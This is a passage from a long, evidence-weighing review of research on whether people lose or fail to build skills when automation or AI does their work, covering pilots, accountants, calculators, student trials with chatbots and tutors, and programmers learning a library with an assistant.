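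The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and had them navigate by radio beacons, a skill all 16 had learned in training but none still practised. Only one pilot made no significant errors. Seven misplaced the point where they had to break off the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading.

The experimenters also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and made one altimeter give a false reading. All 16 pilots said aloud that something was wrong. Five didn't compare the reading with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. So a person may still be able to notice a problem but not have the habit of tracking it down.

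Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they can't show that the pilots had once navigated better. A 1971 study provides some of the missing before-and-after evidence. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots retained their hand-eye skills well but became significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing their position and recognising abnormal situations. US rules reflect a similar difference. Pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments.

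Among the Boeing 747 pilots, those whose thoughts wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots lose the skill when they stop following what the computer is doing, and may keep it if they follow along. If so, people who supervise AI might keep their skills in the same way. But the correlation could also arise because inattentive pilots navigate badly whether or not they have lost any skill.

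In office work, a loss of skill can stay hidden for years. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a Finnish IT company with almost 1,000 employees. For over a decade, specialised software had handled the accounts for its fixed assets (long-lived property such as buildings and equipment). In 2015 managers replaced the software with a general accounting system, and the accountants had to calculate depreciation, the yearly loss in the assets' value, largely by hand. According to Scientific American, the researchers found that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

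Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call this kind of deskilling "latent" because it shows only when the tool is gone. Managers dropped the software for business reasons while it still worked, as they might drop an AI subscription.

The case is fairly thin evidence. The researchers interviewed 16 people and didn't measure anyone's skill before and after. In the first thirteen interviews, only three people mentioned the software. Two of them worked directly on fixed assets and were angry about the extra work, which may have influenced what they said. Earlier research on business software is mixed. Some studies found that auditors who relied on decision aids for years knew less, while a study of company-wide planning systems found no deskilling.

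### Calculators

Calculators are the strongest counterexample, and defenders of AI in schools often cite them. They took over work that pupils had spent years practising, yet the large reviews mostly found benefits. Hembree and Dessart pooled 79 studies in 1986 and found that calculators improved pupils' basic skills in every grade except the fourth, when American children are nine or ten. Ellington later reviewed 54 studies and, as Drijvers reports, found that pupils got better at carrying out operations and solving problems when calculators were an integral part of their lessons and tests. When pupils took the tests without calculators, the results were mixed but showed no harm to their skills.

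*The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* reviewed 34 studies, which typically compared classes taught with and without calculators. It found that pupils who had learned with calculators computed better, especially if they could also use them in the test, so some of the benefit came from using the calculator at the time. Their grasp of concepts hardly changed. Such studies can't show how well adults do long division after thirty years without practice.

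Still, the results are strong evidence against the idea that a skill must suffer whenever a machine does part of the work. A likely explanation is that a calculator does only the arithmetic. A pupil solving a word problem still has to decide what to add or divide, and mixed practice trains this choice of method. The exception in fourth grade would fit this explanation if those children were still learning arithmetic, though one anomalous grade is weak evidence.

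### When losing a skill does harm

The simplest difference between the cases is whether the tool fails or disappears. A working calculator gives the right answer to whatever the user types in, and most people can replace a broken one, but the Finnish accountants lost their tool altogether. How a tool fails also matters. Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", as a calculator with a flat battery does. When an AI agent's analysis is wrong, the error is often not obvious, so the user doesn't know she needs to fall back on her own skill.

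Some skills also support others. A pilot who stops keeping track of the aircraft's position also becomes unable to notice when the computer is taking it to the wrong place. In statistics, knowing when measurements are independent helps people design experiments and read papers, as well as check an AI's analysis. By contrast, a person who can no longer do long division has lost little else, as long as she can still estimate well enough to notice an answer ten times too large. Rinta-Kahila tells Scientific American that GPS has eroded people's ability to navigate, but that generative AI is the first technology to automate various faculties of thinking and interpretation. If he is right, AI will replace skills that support others more often than earlier technologies did.

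Finally, people may keep practising somewhere else. Most of the 747 pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but none of them practised navigation, which may be why their handling held up and their navigation did not. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots in which recent practice predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total flying experience did, so past expertise evidently does not replace recent practice. US rules accordingly allow airline pilots to serve only if they have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

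But the practice has to exercise the skill in question. In the study by Casner and colleagues, seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings, but these seven handled the simulated failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. Similarly, the biology student's supervisor could analyse one dataset by hand every month and still miss the problem with the leaves if every dataset he chose had only one measurement per plant.

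## What do students retain after working with AI?

Experiments on students mostly test for never-skilling, the failure to learn a skill in the first place, and two of the most careful had conflicting results. In Turkey, high-school students who practised mathematics with a plain chatbot did worse on an exam than students who had only their books. In the United States, undergraduates who could use ordinary ChatGPT to study a new topic knew more about it than those who couldn't, both that day and a week later.

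### Mathematics practice in Turkey

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at one large school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they took a closed-book exam without AI. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The groups differed only in the practice, where some classes had just their books and notes, some also had a chat window running GPT-4, and some had a version of the same chat that gave hints.

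Bastani and colleagues print the instructions for both chats in an earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. One practice problem is to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The student has to see that the given line has a slope of 2/3 and that a parallel line has the same slope, which gives y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), or 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. For the hint version, teachers gave the model this solution and a list of likely mistakes, such as reading the slope as 2. The model had to ask for the student's own work first, begin with as little help as possible, and never give the full solution. The plain chat's instructions contained only the problem and directions to tutor the student and follow the student's requests carefully. A student who asked it for the answer usually got one.

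Without AI, students averaged about 28 points out of 100 on the practice problems. The plain chat raised this to 42 (48% more) and the hint version to 65 (127% more). On the exam, students without AI averaged 32 points, and the hint group did about as well. The plain-chat group averaged 27, 17% lower than students without AI. This loss is small, at 0.19 standard deviations, but it appeared right after practice on very similar problems.

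GPT-4 was also often wrong. Bastani and colleagues sent the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", to the plain chat ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. The answer was right 51% of the time. The reasoning was wrong 42% of the time and the arithmetic 8%. If these errors caused the loss, it might not occur with current models, which would get nearly all of these problems right.

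GPT-4's errors probably didn't cause most of the drop in exam scores. If its faulty reasoning had misled the students, they should have done worst on the exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 most often reasoned wrongly about. Bastani and colleagues found no such pattern, though there was a weak sign of one for arithmetic errors. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as reasoning errors did, although high-school students know enough arithmetic to catch many of them. Both findings suggest that students were copying answers. If so, a more accurate chatbot would raise practice scores further and do little for the exam.

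Unlike the plain chat, the hint version withheld answers and had the correct solution to work from. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences, though the analysis of errors suggests that withholding answers mattered more. The hint version only prevented a loss. Its users scored more than twice as high in practice as students with a textbook but did no better on the exam. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which describes a campus AI tutor, rightly warns against reading this result as evidence of a learning gain.

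The students misjudged how the AI had affected their learning. Those with the plain chat didn't think they had learned less, and those with the hint version thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have without it.

### Thirty-five minutes on an unfamiliar topic

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the trial behind the gain of 0.27 standard deviations in Fan's review. In it, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone had an introductory text and could search the web. About half could also use AI, and had a ChatGPT account open on the screen. They all then took a five-question multiple-choice test without help. About a week later they came back and, again without AI,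 answered ten new questions and wrote a second essay, which they had not been told to expect.

On the first test, students without AI got 56.3% of the questions right, and students allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later, the first group scored 49.5% and the second scored 5.1 points higher. Because the tests were short, these leads equal about a third of a question on the first test and half a question on the second. Only 68% of the students allowed to use AI did so, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that the immediate gain among those who did was about 10 points.

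The share of students who broke the rules on the first test was 12.6 percentage points higher in the AI group. Contractor and Reyes calculate that this could explain at most about a third of the immediate gain, and it can't easily explain why the AI group also did better on different questions a week later. A more likely explanation is that the AI group spent more time reading and searching and less time writing, though both groups worked for about 33 minutes.

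The results for essays were different. When AI was available, the AI group's essays were only slightly better overall, and the difference could have been due to chance. Everyone wrote the second essay unaided. In that essay, the students who had studied with AI wrote more clearly (by 0.30 standard deviations) and kept closer to the question (by 0.26). Their overall quality was 0.20 higher, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

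### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

In Turkey, students with the plain chat mostly asked for the answer. At Middlebury, 57% of the students who were free to use AI asked it to explain a concept, and 31% asked it to draft text. Incentives don't obviously account for the difference, since both experiments rewarded the assisted work as well as the unaided test. The Middlebury students were older, had strong academic records, and may have been better at using a chatbot to study. Even among them, the quarter with the lowest grades or admission-test scores gained almost nothing (about 0.05 standard deviations).

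Contractor and Reyes used a language model to sort the students' conversations into delegating use and explanatory use, which they call automation and augmentation. The effects below are differences, in standard deviations, between each kind of user and all the students who had no AI.

| | Essay quality, with AI | Essay quality, a week later without AI | First test | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
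| Delegating use | +0.54 | +0.02 | +0.33 | +0.19 |
| Explanatory use | +0.05 | +0.22 | +0.44 | +0.29 |

The students who delegated their essays to ChatGPT handed in much better work but then lost the whole advantage, so the quality had evidently come from ChatGPT. The students who used it for explanations did have a later advantage in essays, though this might be chance. The delegating students didn't do worse than the comparison group on either test. They had an introductory text in front of them and may have retained some of the essay's content as they edited it.

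Only about 30 students delegated. This comparison is also weaker than the main experiment because the students, like the engineers in Anthropic's trial, chose how to use the AI. *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026) found that studying with AI crowded out other study without changing exam results overall. Students who pasted practice questions into the chatbot attempted more questions and did worse on the final exam, but they too chose how to use the AI, and weaker students may have pasted more.

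### The other trials

Contractor and Reyes also pool their own results with those of 13 other randomised trials, including the one in Turkey. Every trial tested students without AI and had a comparison group that never used it. The average effect is a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The table gives results from most of these trials.

| What students studied | Help during practice | Effect on unaided test (standard deviations) |
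|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Turkey | Plain GPT-4 chat | −0.19 |
| School mathematics, Turkey | Hint version | −0.01 |
| School mathematics, Sierra Leone | Gemini's guided mode, in half of lessons for eight weeks | +0.26 |
| Java programming, Munich | Plain ChatGPT | −0.01 |
| Java programming, Munich | AI tutor with built-in guidance | −0.07 |
| Python, ages 10 to 17 | AI code generator | −0.05 at once, +0.41 a week later |
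| Python, German universities | ChatGPT | +0.25 and +0.42 in two experiments |
| Economics texts, Berlin | AI tutor throughout | +0.34 |
| Economics texts, Berlin | AI tutor only after ten minutes of reading | +0.13 |
| Construction engineering | AI with a structured way of prompting | +0.86 |
| Construction engineering | AI without guidance | +0.09 |
| Orthopaedics, China | ChatGPT instead of ordinary web resources | +0.40 |
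| Radiation biology for dentists, Cyprus | ChatGPT instead of a literature search | +0.52 |

The results vary so much that the average is of little use for predicting the effect in a particular classroom. Several of the larger gains come from small trials (the construction study had 95 students and the Cypriot one 77), and many of the results are too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. But the table is evidence against the view that practising with AI generally leaves students knowing less.

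The evidence is also mixed on whether restricting the AI protects learning. Guidance made a large difference in construction engineering and removed the harm in Turkey. In Munich, a tutor with built-in guidance did no better than plain ChatGPT, and both raised scores on the exercise without improving what students knew afterwards. In Berlin, students who had the tutor from the start seem to have learned more than those who first had to read alone, although the theory of desirable difficulties might suggest the opposite.

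The kind of task may explain part of the variation. In Turkey, the AI could solve the type of problem that was later on the exam, so students who let it do so missed the practice. At Middlebury, ChatGPT could write the essay, but the test covered facts and concepts, which students can reasonably learn by reading a good explanation. The clear gains in orthopaedics and radiation biology fit this account, as do the results near zero in the Java exercise. The mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone fit it less well, unless the AI's guided mode left pupils to do most of the solving.

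A separate meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference in effect between tasks in which students solve problems and tasks in which they acquire knowledge, nor between disciplines, model versions or lengths of study. This is a good reason not to read too much into a table of a dozen trials. However, "problem-solving" covers both students who solve the problems themselves and students who watch an AI solve them, and the average effect across the two groups could easily be close to the average for any other task.

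### What the comparison group was doing

An AI tutor can look excellent when compared with a poor alternative. The orthopaedics students in the comparison group searched the web, and the Turkish students had a textbook and their notes. A more demanding alternative can reverse the result. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that compared secondary-school pupils who relied on AI-generated notes with others who made their own. Those with the AI's notes found the reading easier but remembered less of it.

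The largest trial in ordinary schools had an unusually realistic comparison group. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two school years. Pupils who were behind in mathematics already attended daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, these pupils practised on Khan Academy, a website with exercises and videos, together with Khanmigo, its AI tutor, which asks guiding questions and withholds answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the 18 schools already included some practice software without conversational AI.

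Pupils in the chosen grades gained 1.3 national percentile ranks per term on the district's regular mathematics test, or about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year. The gain was 0.02 in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 in the second, when pupils practised more. Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, prefers a figure of 0.14 in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. Oreopoulos and Low report that figure as the implied effect of a full second year in the programme. They scaled up the average because many pupils improved enough to leave the remedial sessions but stayed in the study. The calculation assumes that pupils who left kept no benefit, so 0.14 is likely to be too high if they kept some.

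None of these figures isolates the effect of the AI. The gain per hour of practice was close to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without Khanmigo, and pupils hardly used the tutor. Nearly all (96%) sent it at least one message during the second year, but the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39% of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and another 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Only one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often pupils used the tutor.

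The trial therefore provides little evidence about what pupils would learn from an AI tutor if they talked to it. It does suggest that the pupils who most need help may ignore a tutor that refuses to do the work, which is a different failure from the one in Turkey. Another experiment in the same county, *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, comes closer to testing the AI itself, because over 6,000 pupils used the same practice software with or without AI. Pupils with AI attempted fewer questions but answered more accurately, and after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. However, these results measure how pupils performed while they had help. In a smaller experiment in the district, Oreopoulos and colleagues tested pupils a week later and found small, imprecisely estimated positive effects.

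Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-designed class built around active problem-solving. Harvard undergraduates took two physics lessons, one in the class and the other with the tutor, which was made for the course. The researchers randomised which lesson was taught which way. According to Oreopoulos and Low, students learned roughly twice as much with the tutor, as measured by a test immediately afterwards. Live in the Future reports that the trial had 194 students, who spent 49 minutes with the tutor and 60 in class. The result shows that a carefully built tutor can beat a good class at introducing new material. Some of the advantage may come from students working at their own pace, which is hard to do in any class. The trial didn't measure what students remembered later in the term.

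### Weeks, months and years later

The exam in Turkey followed immediately after practice, so it can't show whether the loss would have grown or faded. The evidence on longer delays conflicts. Contractor and Reyes found a lasting gain, which they say agrees with the only two other retention studies they know of. One of these, the Python trial with 10- to 17-year-olds in the table, found only a marginal gain. But Contractor and Reyes leave out a 2025 study by Barcaui, in which undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did substantially worse on tests several weeks later. According to Choudhuri and colleagues, Barcaui attributes the worse results to students skipping the effortful parts of studying, such as quizzing themselves and taking notes.

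The longest study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), tracked 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 over 30 months. The students took closed-book exams every month. After they took up AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and the time they spent on homework fell by 30%, but their monthly exam scores fell by 20% within six months. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 18% and 24% respectively, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

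Strömberg and colleagues did not randomise who used AI. According to The Decoder, students discovered it at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each student's results after starting with the change over the same period among students who hadn't started. This accounts for fixed differences between students, such as ability, but not for other changes that coincide with taking up AI. For example, a student who loses interest in school in March may start using AI for homework that month and would have done worse in April even without it. The losses are also very large for a change in how students do homework, which is a reason for caution.

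FutureEd describes a study of the online mathematics platform ALEKS, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), whose results make loss of interest a less likely explanation. Students' behaviour changed only when they worked unsupervised on problems that are easy to hand to an AI, whereas bored students would probably have rushed through every kind of problem. But the researchers couldn't see whether anyone was using AI.

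Strömberg and colleagues found that the losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework exceptionally fast and scored highly on it, a sign that AI was doing it for them. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. This may be the best clue to why the Chinese and Middlebury results differ. Students in the Middlebury laboratory had 35 minutes and little else to do, so those who saved time on writing spent it on reading, whereas students at home can spend the saved time on anything. Contractor and Reyes make this point and say their results show how much students learn per hour with AI, not whether they will learn more overall.

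The Chinese students also kept giving their homework to AI month after month, while the Middlebury students used ChatGPT in a single sitting. A loss that takes two years to appear may reflect two years of missed practice rather than slow forgetting of what students had learned with AI, so the two-year and one-week results could both be right. To test this, researchers would have to randomise AI use for a whole school year in ordinary homework, where students can stop as soon as the work is done.

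### What students report about their own habits

Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics at five North American universities to find out whether regular use of AI changes how students approach their work in general. They asked how far students trusted AI, how routinely they used it, and about three habits: reflecting on one's own understanding, wanting to know why something works, and questioning evidence and assumptions. Students who trusted AI and used it routinely reported that all three habits were weaker. Those who were keen on technology, comfortable with risk and confident with computers were more prone to this, and earlier experience with AI did not make students less prone to it.

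Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which using AI weakens these habits and the weaker habits lead to more reliance on AI. Their survey can't establish this, because their statistical model estimates how strongly trust, use and habits go together but takes the direction of cause from the theories they started with. Students who never much cared why a method works may take to AI most readily, which would produce much the same pattern. Nobody tested the students either, so it is unclear whether a weaker habit in the questionnaire means a weaker grasp of the subject.

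Self-reports are a particularly doubtful guide here. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* and the Middlebury trial both found that students misjudge how AI affects their learning. Middlebury students who hadn't been allowed AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25 percentage points, about five times the real effect, although those who had used it guessed close to the real figure. Students also seem to understate how much they delegate. In surveys cited by *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), 46% of students in these subjects used AI as a shortcut to answers and 54% used it to support their own reasoning. The homework records in China suggest that a much larger share of AI use is delegation, though those students were younger. When Contractor and Reyes compared students' accounts of their AI use with their ChatGPT logs,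 the logs showed more drafting and editing than the students had reported.

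## What do adults retain after doing unfamiliar technical work with AI?

Adults usually learn new technical skills at work, while trying to get something else done. When a team adopts a new library, its programmers read a short guide, write some code and fix what breaks. Their employer sees the finished code but rarely checks what they learned from writing it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) recreated this situation in a trial at Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, and later quizzed the engineers on what they had learned. Those who had AI help did worse on the quiz.

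### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 people, mostly freelance or professional programmers, who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for asynchronous programming. Asynchronous programs can work on other tasks while they wait for one to finish. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic's summary describes the group as mostly junior. They were novices only at Trio, so the trial tests whether AI use keeps people from acquiring a new skill (never-skilling), not whether it erodes skills they already have (deskilling).

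The programmers had 35 minutes to write two pieces of code: a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions, examples and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution if they asked. All 52 then took a quiz without AI, with 14 questions worth 27 points. They had to find bugs, work out what a piece of code does and explain the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because anyone can fix a syntax error with a quick search.

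According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The published figures differ slightly. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15%, but calls it 17%, and Anthropic's chart puts the group without AI at about 65%. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in a trial of only 52 people. The effect size was 0.74, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred trials (p = 0.01).

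The assistant didn't save much time either. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance, although four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, though it could have written all the code in seconds.

The AI group fell furthest behind on the debugging questions and least far behind on reading code. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, but they have a good explanation for it. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some of these errors teach a lot about Trio. For example, trio.sleep(1) only creates an object that describes a pause, and the program doesn't pause unless the programmer writes "await" in front. If "await" is missing, Python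 warns that something was never awaited, and the programmer has to work out what that means. The quiz tested this idea, but someone who pasted in the assistant's correct code never saw the warning.

This matches how people seem to learn most technical skills, which is by trying, failing and working out what went wrong. It also means that the programmers with AI were weakest at the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. But the trial can't show that the errors caused the learning, because it didn't randomise how many errors people met.

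Unlike the students in Turkey, these programmers seem to have had some idea of what they had missed. Those with AI rated their own learning lower than the others rated theirs. Afterwards, some said they had been lazy or wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers who had AI into six groups.

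| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for all the code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 | 35% |
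| Had the assistant repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers who worked without AI. The twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. Taken at face value, these results mean that using the assistant greatly harmed people who delegated work to it but not those who used it for explanations.

This result may be misleading. The groups are tiny, and the 86% is the average of two people. The programmers also chose their own way of working. Those who repeatedly had the assistant fix their code were the slowest and scored lowest, as one would expect if they were struggling from the start. Presumably some of the programmers without AI were struggling too, but their scores are included in the 67% average. If Shen and Tamkin had divided that group by how people worked, they might also have found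 high and low scorers there. Anthropic says that the patterns don't establish what caused the difference in learning.

Some people in the AI group pasted the assistant's code into their files and others typed it out by hand, which took longer, but the two groups did about equally well on the quiz. So if using AI for explanations does protect learning, it probably isn't just because it slows people down.

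### Charging for help

Researchers can partly address the problem of self-chosen use by letting people decide when to ask for help but randomly varying its price. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) did this in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* with 124 American graduates who solved logic puzzles. Each puzzle gave five clues about the order of six objects. People worked alone for about eight minutes, practised for twenty, and then worked alone again. During practice, two groups could press a button that showed the correct place of one randomly chosen object. Each press cost 1.5 cents of their bonus in one group and 2.7 cents in the other. A third group had no button.

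The "AI" was a simulation that was always right and gave no explanations, so it resembles an assistant that gives part of the answer. People with the cheaper help button pressed it about twice as often as those with the expensive one (6.7 times against 3.3). Everyone got better at the puzzles, but people with cheap help improved least. Between the first and last stages, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.32 for people with cheap help, 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.95 for those with none.

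These differences are in the order expected if help displaced learning, but they are weak evidence. Wu and colleagues used a lenient test that looked only for differences in the predicted direction and accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm. At the end, all three groups were equally accurate. They differed most clearly in speed. The cheap-help group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, and the others took about 90. Of the 82 people who had the help button, 33 never pressed it.

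Wu and colleagues then looked at how long people worked on each puzzle before asking for help. Those who spent more of the practice time working alone improved more, while the number of times they asked for help did not predict improvement. This supports the idea that improvement depends on how much thinking people do for themselves, not on whether they use AI. But people chose how long to persevere, and the relationship could have been due to chance once Wu and colleagues accounted for which group people were in.

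### After two days, and with agents

The quiz on Trio came straight after the work, so it can't show what the programmers would have known a week later. The gap might have narrowed by then, because those without AI had more to forget. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) gives some evidence that such a gap can persist. It tested 55 programming students on code they had just handed in. Those who had worked without AI scored 53% and those who had used it scored 41%, an effect size of about 0.75, which is almost exactly what Shen and Tamkin found. The gap was the same two days later, when 41% of the students who had used AI couldn't recall a single line of their code, compared with 4% of the others.

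The students without AI also spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks (11.4 minutes, compared with 5.9), so some of their advantage may come simply from spending more time with the code. Similarly, the Chinese students who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

Shen and Tamkin's assistant was also modest by current standards. It answered questions in a chat window, and the programmer had to decide what to ask and what to do with the reply. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to harm learning more, because users don't even have to compose a question. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested people on websites they had built, and found that those who had used coding agents understood their own code less well. They were worse at recalling the names of functions, recognising pieces of their code and saying what a function was for, but about as good as the others at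 predicting how changes to the code would affect the website.

That exception could mean that people who work with agents still understand what their program does, but not how. If so, they could still notice a button that does nothing, but not a flaw hidden in the code. Alternatively, the questions may have been too easy, as the paper suggests.

Two features of Shen and Tamkin's trial may have exaggerated the loss. First, they told the programmers to expect a quiz but also to work as fast as they could, which encourages delegating to the AI. Second, the programmers earned a flat $150 and had no job that required Trio, so they had little reason to learn it. Many jobs also reward speed, but a programmer who expects to use a library for years has more reason to understand it than these participants did.

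Shen and Tamkin did the work at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants. The main result is unlikely to help sales, although the suggestion that careful users lose nothing suits the company better. They submitted their grading scheme before the trial and have published annotated transcripts of the sessions, so others can check how they sorted the programmers.

### Giving up sooner

People who have used AI may do worse without it because they missed practice, or because they no longer feel like making the effort. Liu, Christian and colleagues tried to measure both causes in three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026).

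In the first, 354 people solved fraction problems such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. To solve this one by hand, they had to convert 2/3 and 1/4 to twelfths, add them to get 11/12, and multiply by 3/5 to get 11/20. Half of them could use GPT-5 on the first twelve problems. Liu and colleagues had given it the solutions, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to solve alone. The first was the problem above, which everyone had already seen during practice. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

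On the last three problems, people who had used AI got 57% right and skipped 20%, while the others got 74% right and skipped 11%. These are large differences after about ten minutes with a chatbot, but the experiment had a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues wanted to leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. People with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. This rule, along with an attention check that a few people failed, removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. The group without AI therefore lost most of its weakest people, while the group with AI kept most of them.

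By a rough calculation, the difference in dropout could account for the whole gap. If the same share of the AI group had dropped out, it would have lost another 44 people. If those 44 all got every test problem wrong, the rest of the AI group would have averaged about 75%, and the gap would disappear. That assumption is extreme, but the possibility means that the first experiment can't establish the size of the effect, or even that there is one.

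Liu and colleagues fixed the problem in a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers used those results to decide whom to exclude. They dropped about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave people without AI a panel of worked examples and removed it before the test, so that both groups lost something from their screens.

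In this experiment, the AI group solved 71% of the problems and the others solved 77%. The effect size was 0.20, less than half the 0.45 in the first experiment. The difference is still unlikely to be chance, but it amounts to about a fifth of a problem on a three-problem test. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the others 7%, a difference that could well be chance. Because this was the largest and best controlled of the three experiments, 0.20 is a better estimate for arithmetic than the 0.42 that Fan's review gives for the whole set.

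Liu and colleagues also asked the people with AI how they had used it.

| Group in the second experiment | People | Solved on the test | Skipped on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI, used it mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Had AI, used it for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI, said they didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Had no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

This looks like the pattern among the Trio programmers, with the loss confined to people who delegated. But the third row shows that the four groups weren't equally able, even though they had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start. People who ignored the assistant had the same practice as people who never had one, yet they scored 12 points higher. The most likely reason is that confident or determined people chose to do without it. If so, people who were less able or less determined probably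 chose to ask for answers, and some of their poor result would have happened anyway.

In the third experiment, 201 people answered questions about pairs of short texts that disagreed. Some used GPT-5 for the first five questions, and everyone answered the next three without it. On those three, people who had used AI got 76% right, compared with 89% for the others. They also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for the others. In this experiment, Liu and colleagues counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time.

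Of these results, this one is the most informative about effort. An adult can't lose the ability to read in ten minutes, and five practice questions would hardly have improved the reading of the people without AI. Some of the people who had used AI had evidently stopped trying. Skipped questions explain only part of the thirteen-point gap. Even if the AI group had correctly answered every extra question it skipped, about six points would remain. Those could come from people who answered carelessly but didn't give up entirely.

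Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI might make people less persistent. People used to getting answers in seconds may find their own thinking unreasonably slow, and people who never work through a hard problem alone may not find out that they can. Another possible explanation is that participants resented losing the assistant without notice and saw no reason to work hard for the same pay. That reaction to the experiment might fade within the hour. Liu and colleagues could have tested this by paying for correct answers or bringing people back the next day, but they did neither, and they say they don't know how long the effect lasts.

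Liu and colleagues also relied on asking participants not to use outside help. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, which used a different recruitment site, 25% to 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it despite instructions not to, so the researchers moved to a site where they could record screens. If some of Liu and colleagues' participants cheated on the test, the true scores in either group could be lower than reported.

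If the effect on persistence lasts, it would matter for checking work as well as for learning. A programmer who is able to find a bug will still miss it if they give up too soon.

### Consultants doing data science

In the experiments so far, most people could have done the work without AI. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, instead gave people work that was mostly beyond them. In the spring of 2024, consultants at Boston Consulting Group each attempted two of three data-science tasks, with 90 minutes per task. One task was to write Python code to clean and combine two datasets, although more than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics. Another was to answer statistics questions, including what was wrong with a flawed AI-generated analysis plan. The third was to build a model to predict football results. Half of the consultants had GPT-4 and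 some training in using it, while the other half learned to use Google and programming question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow.

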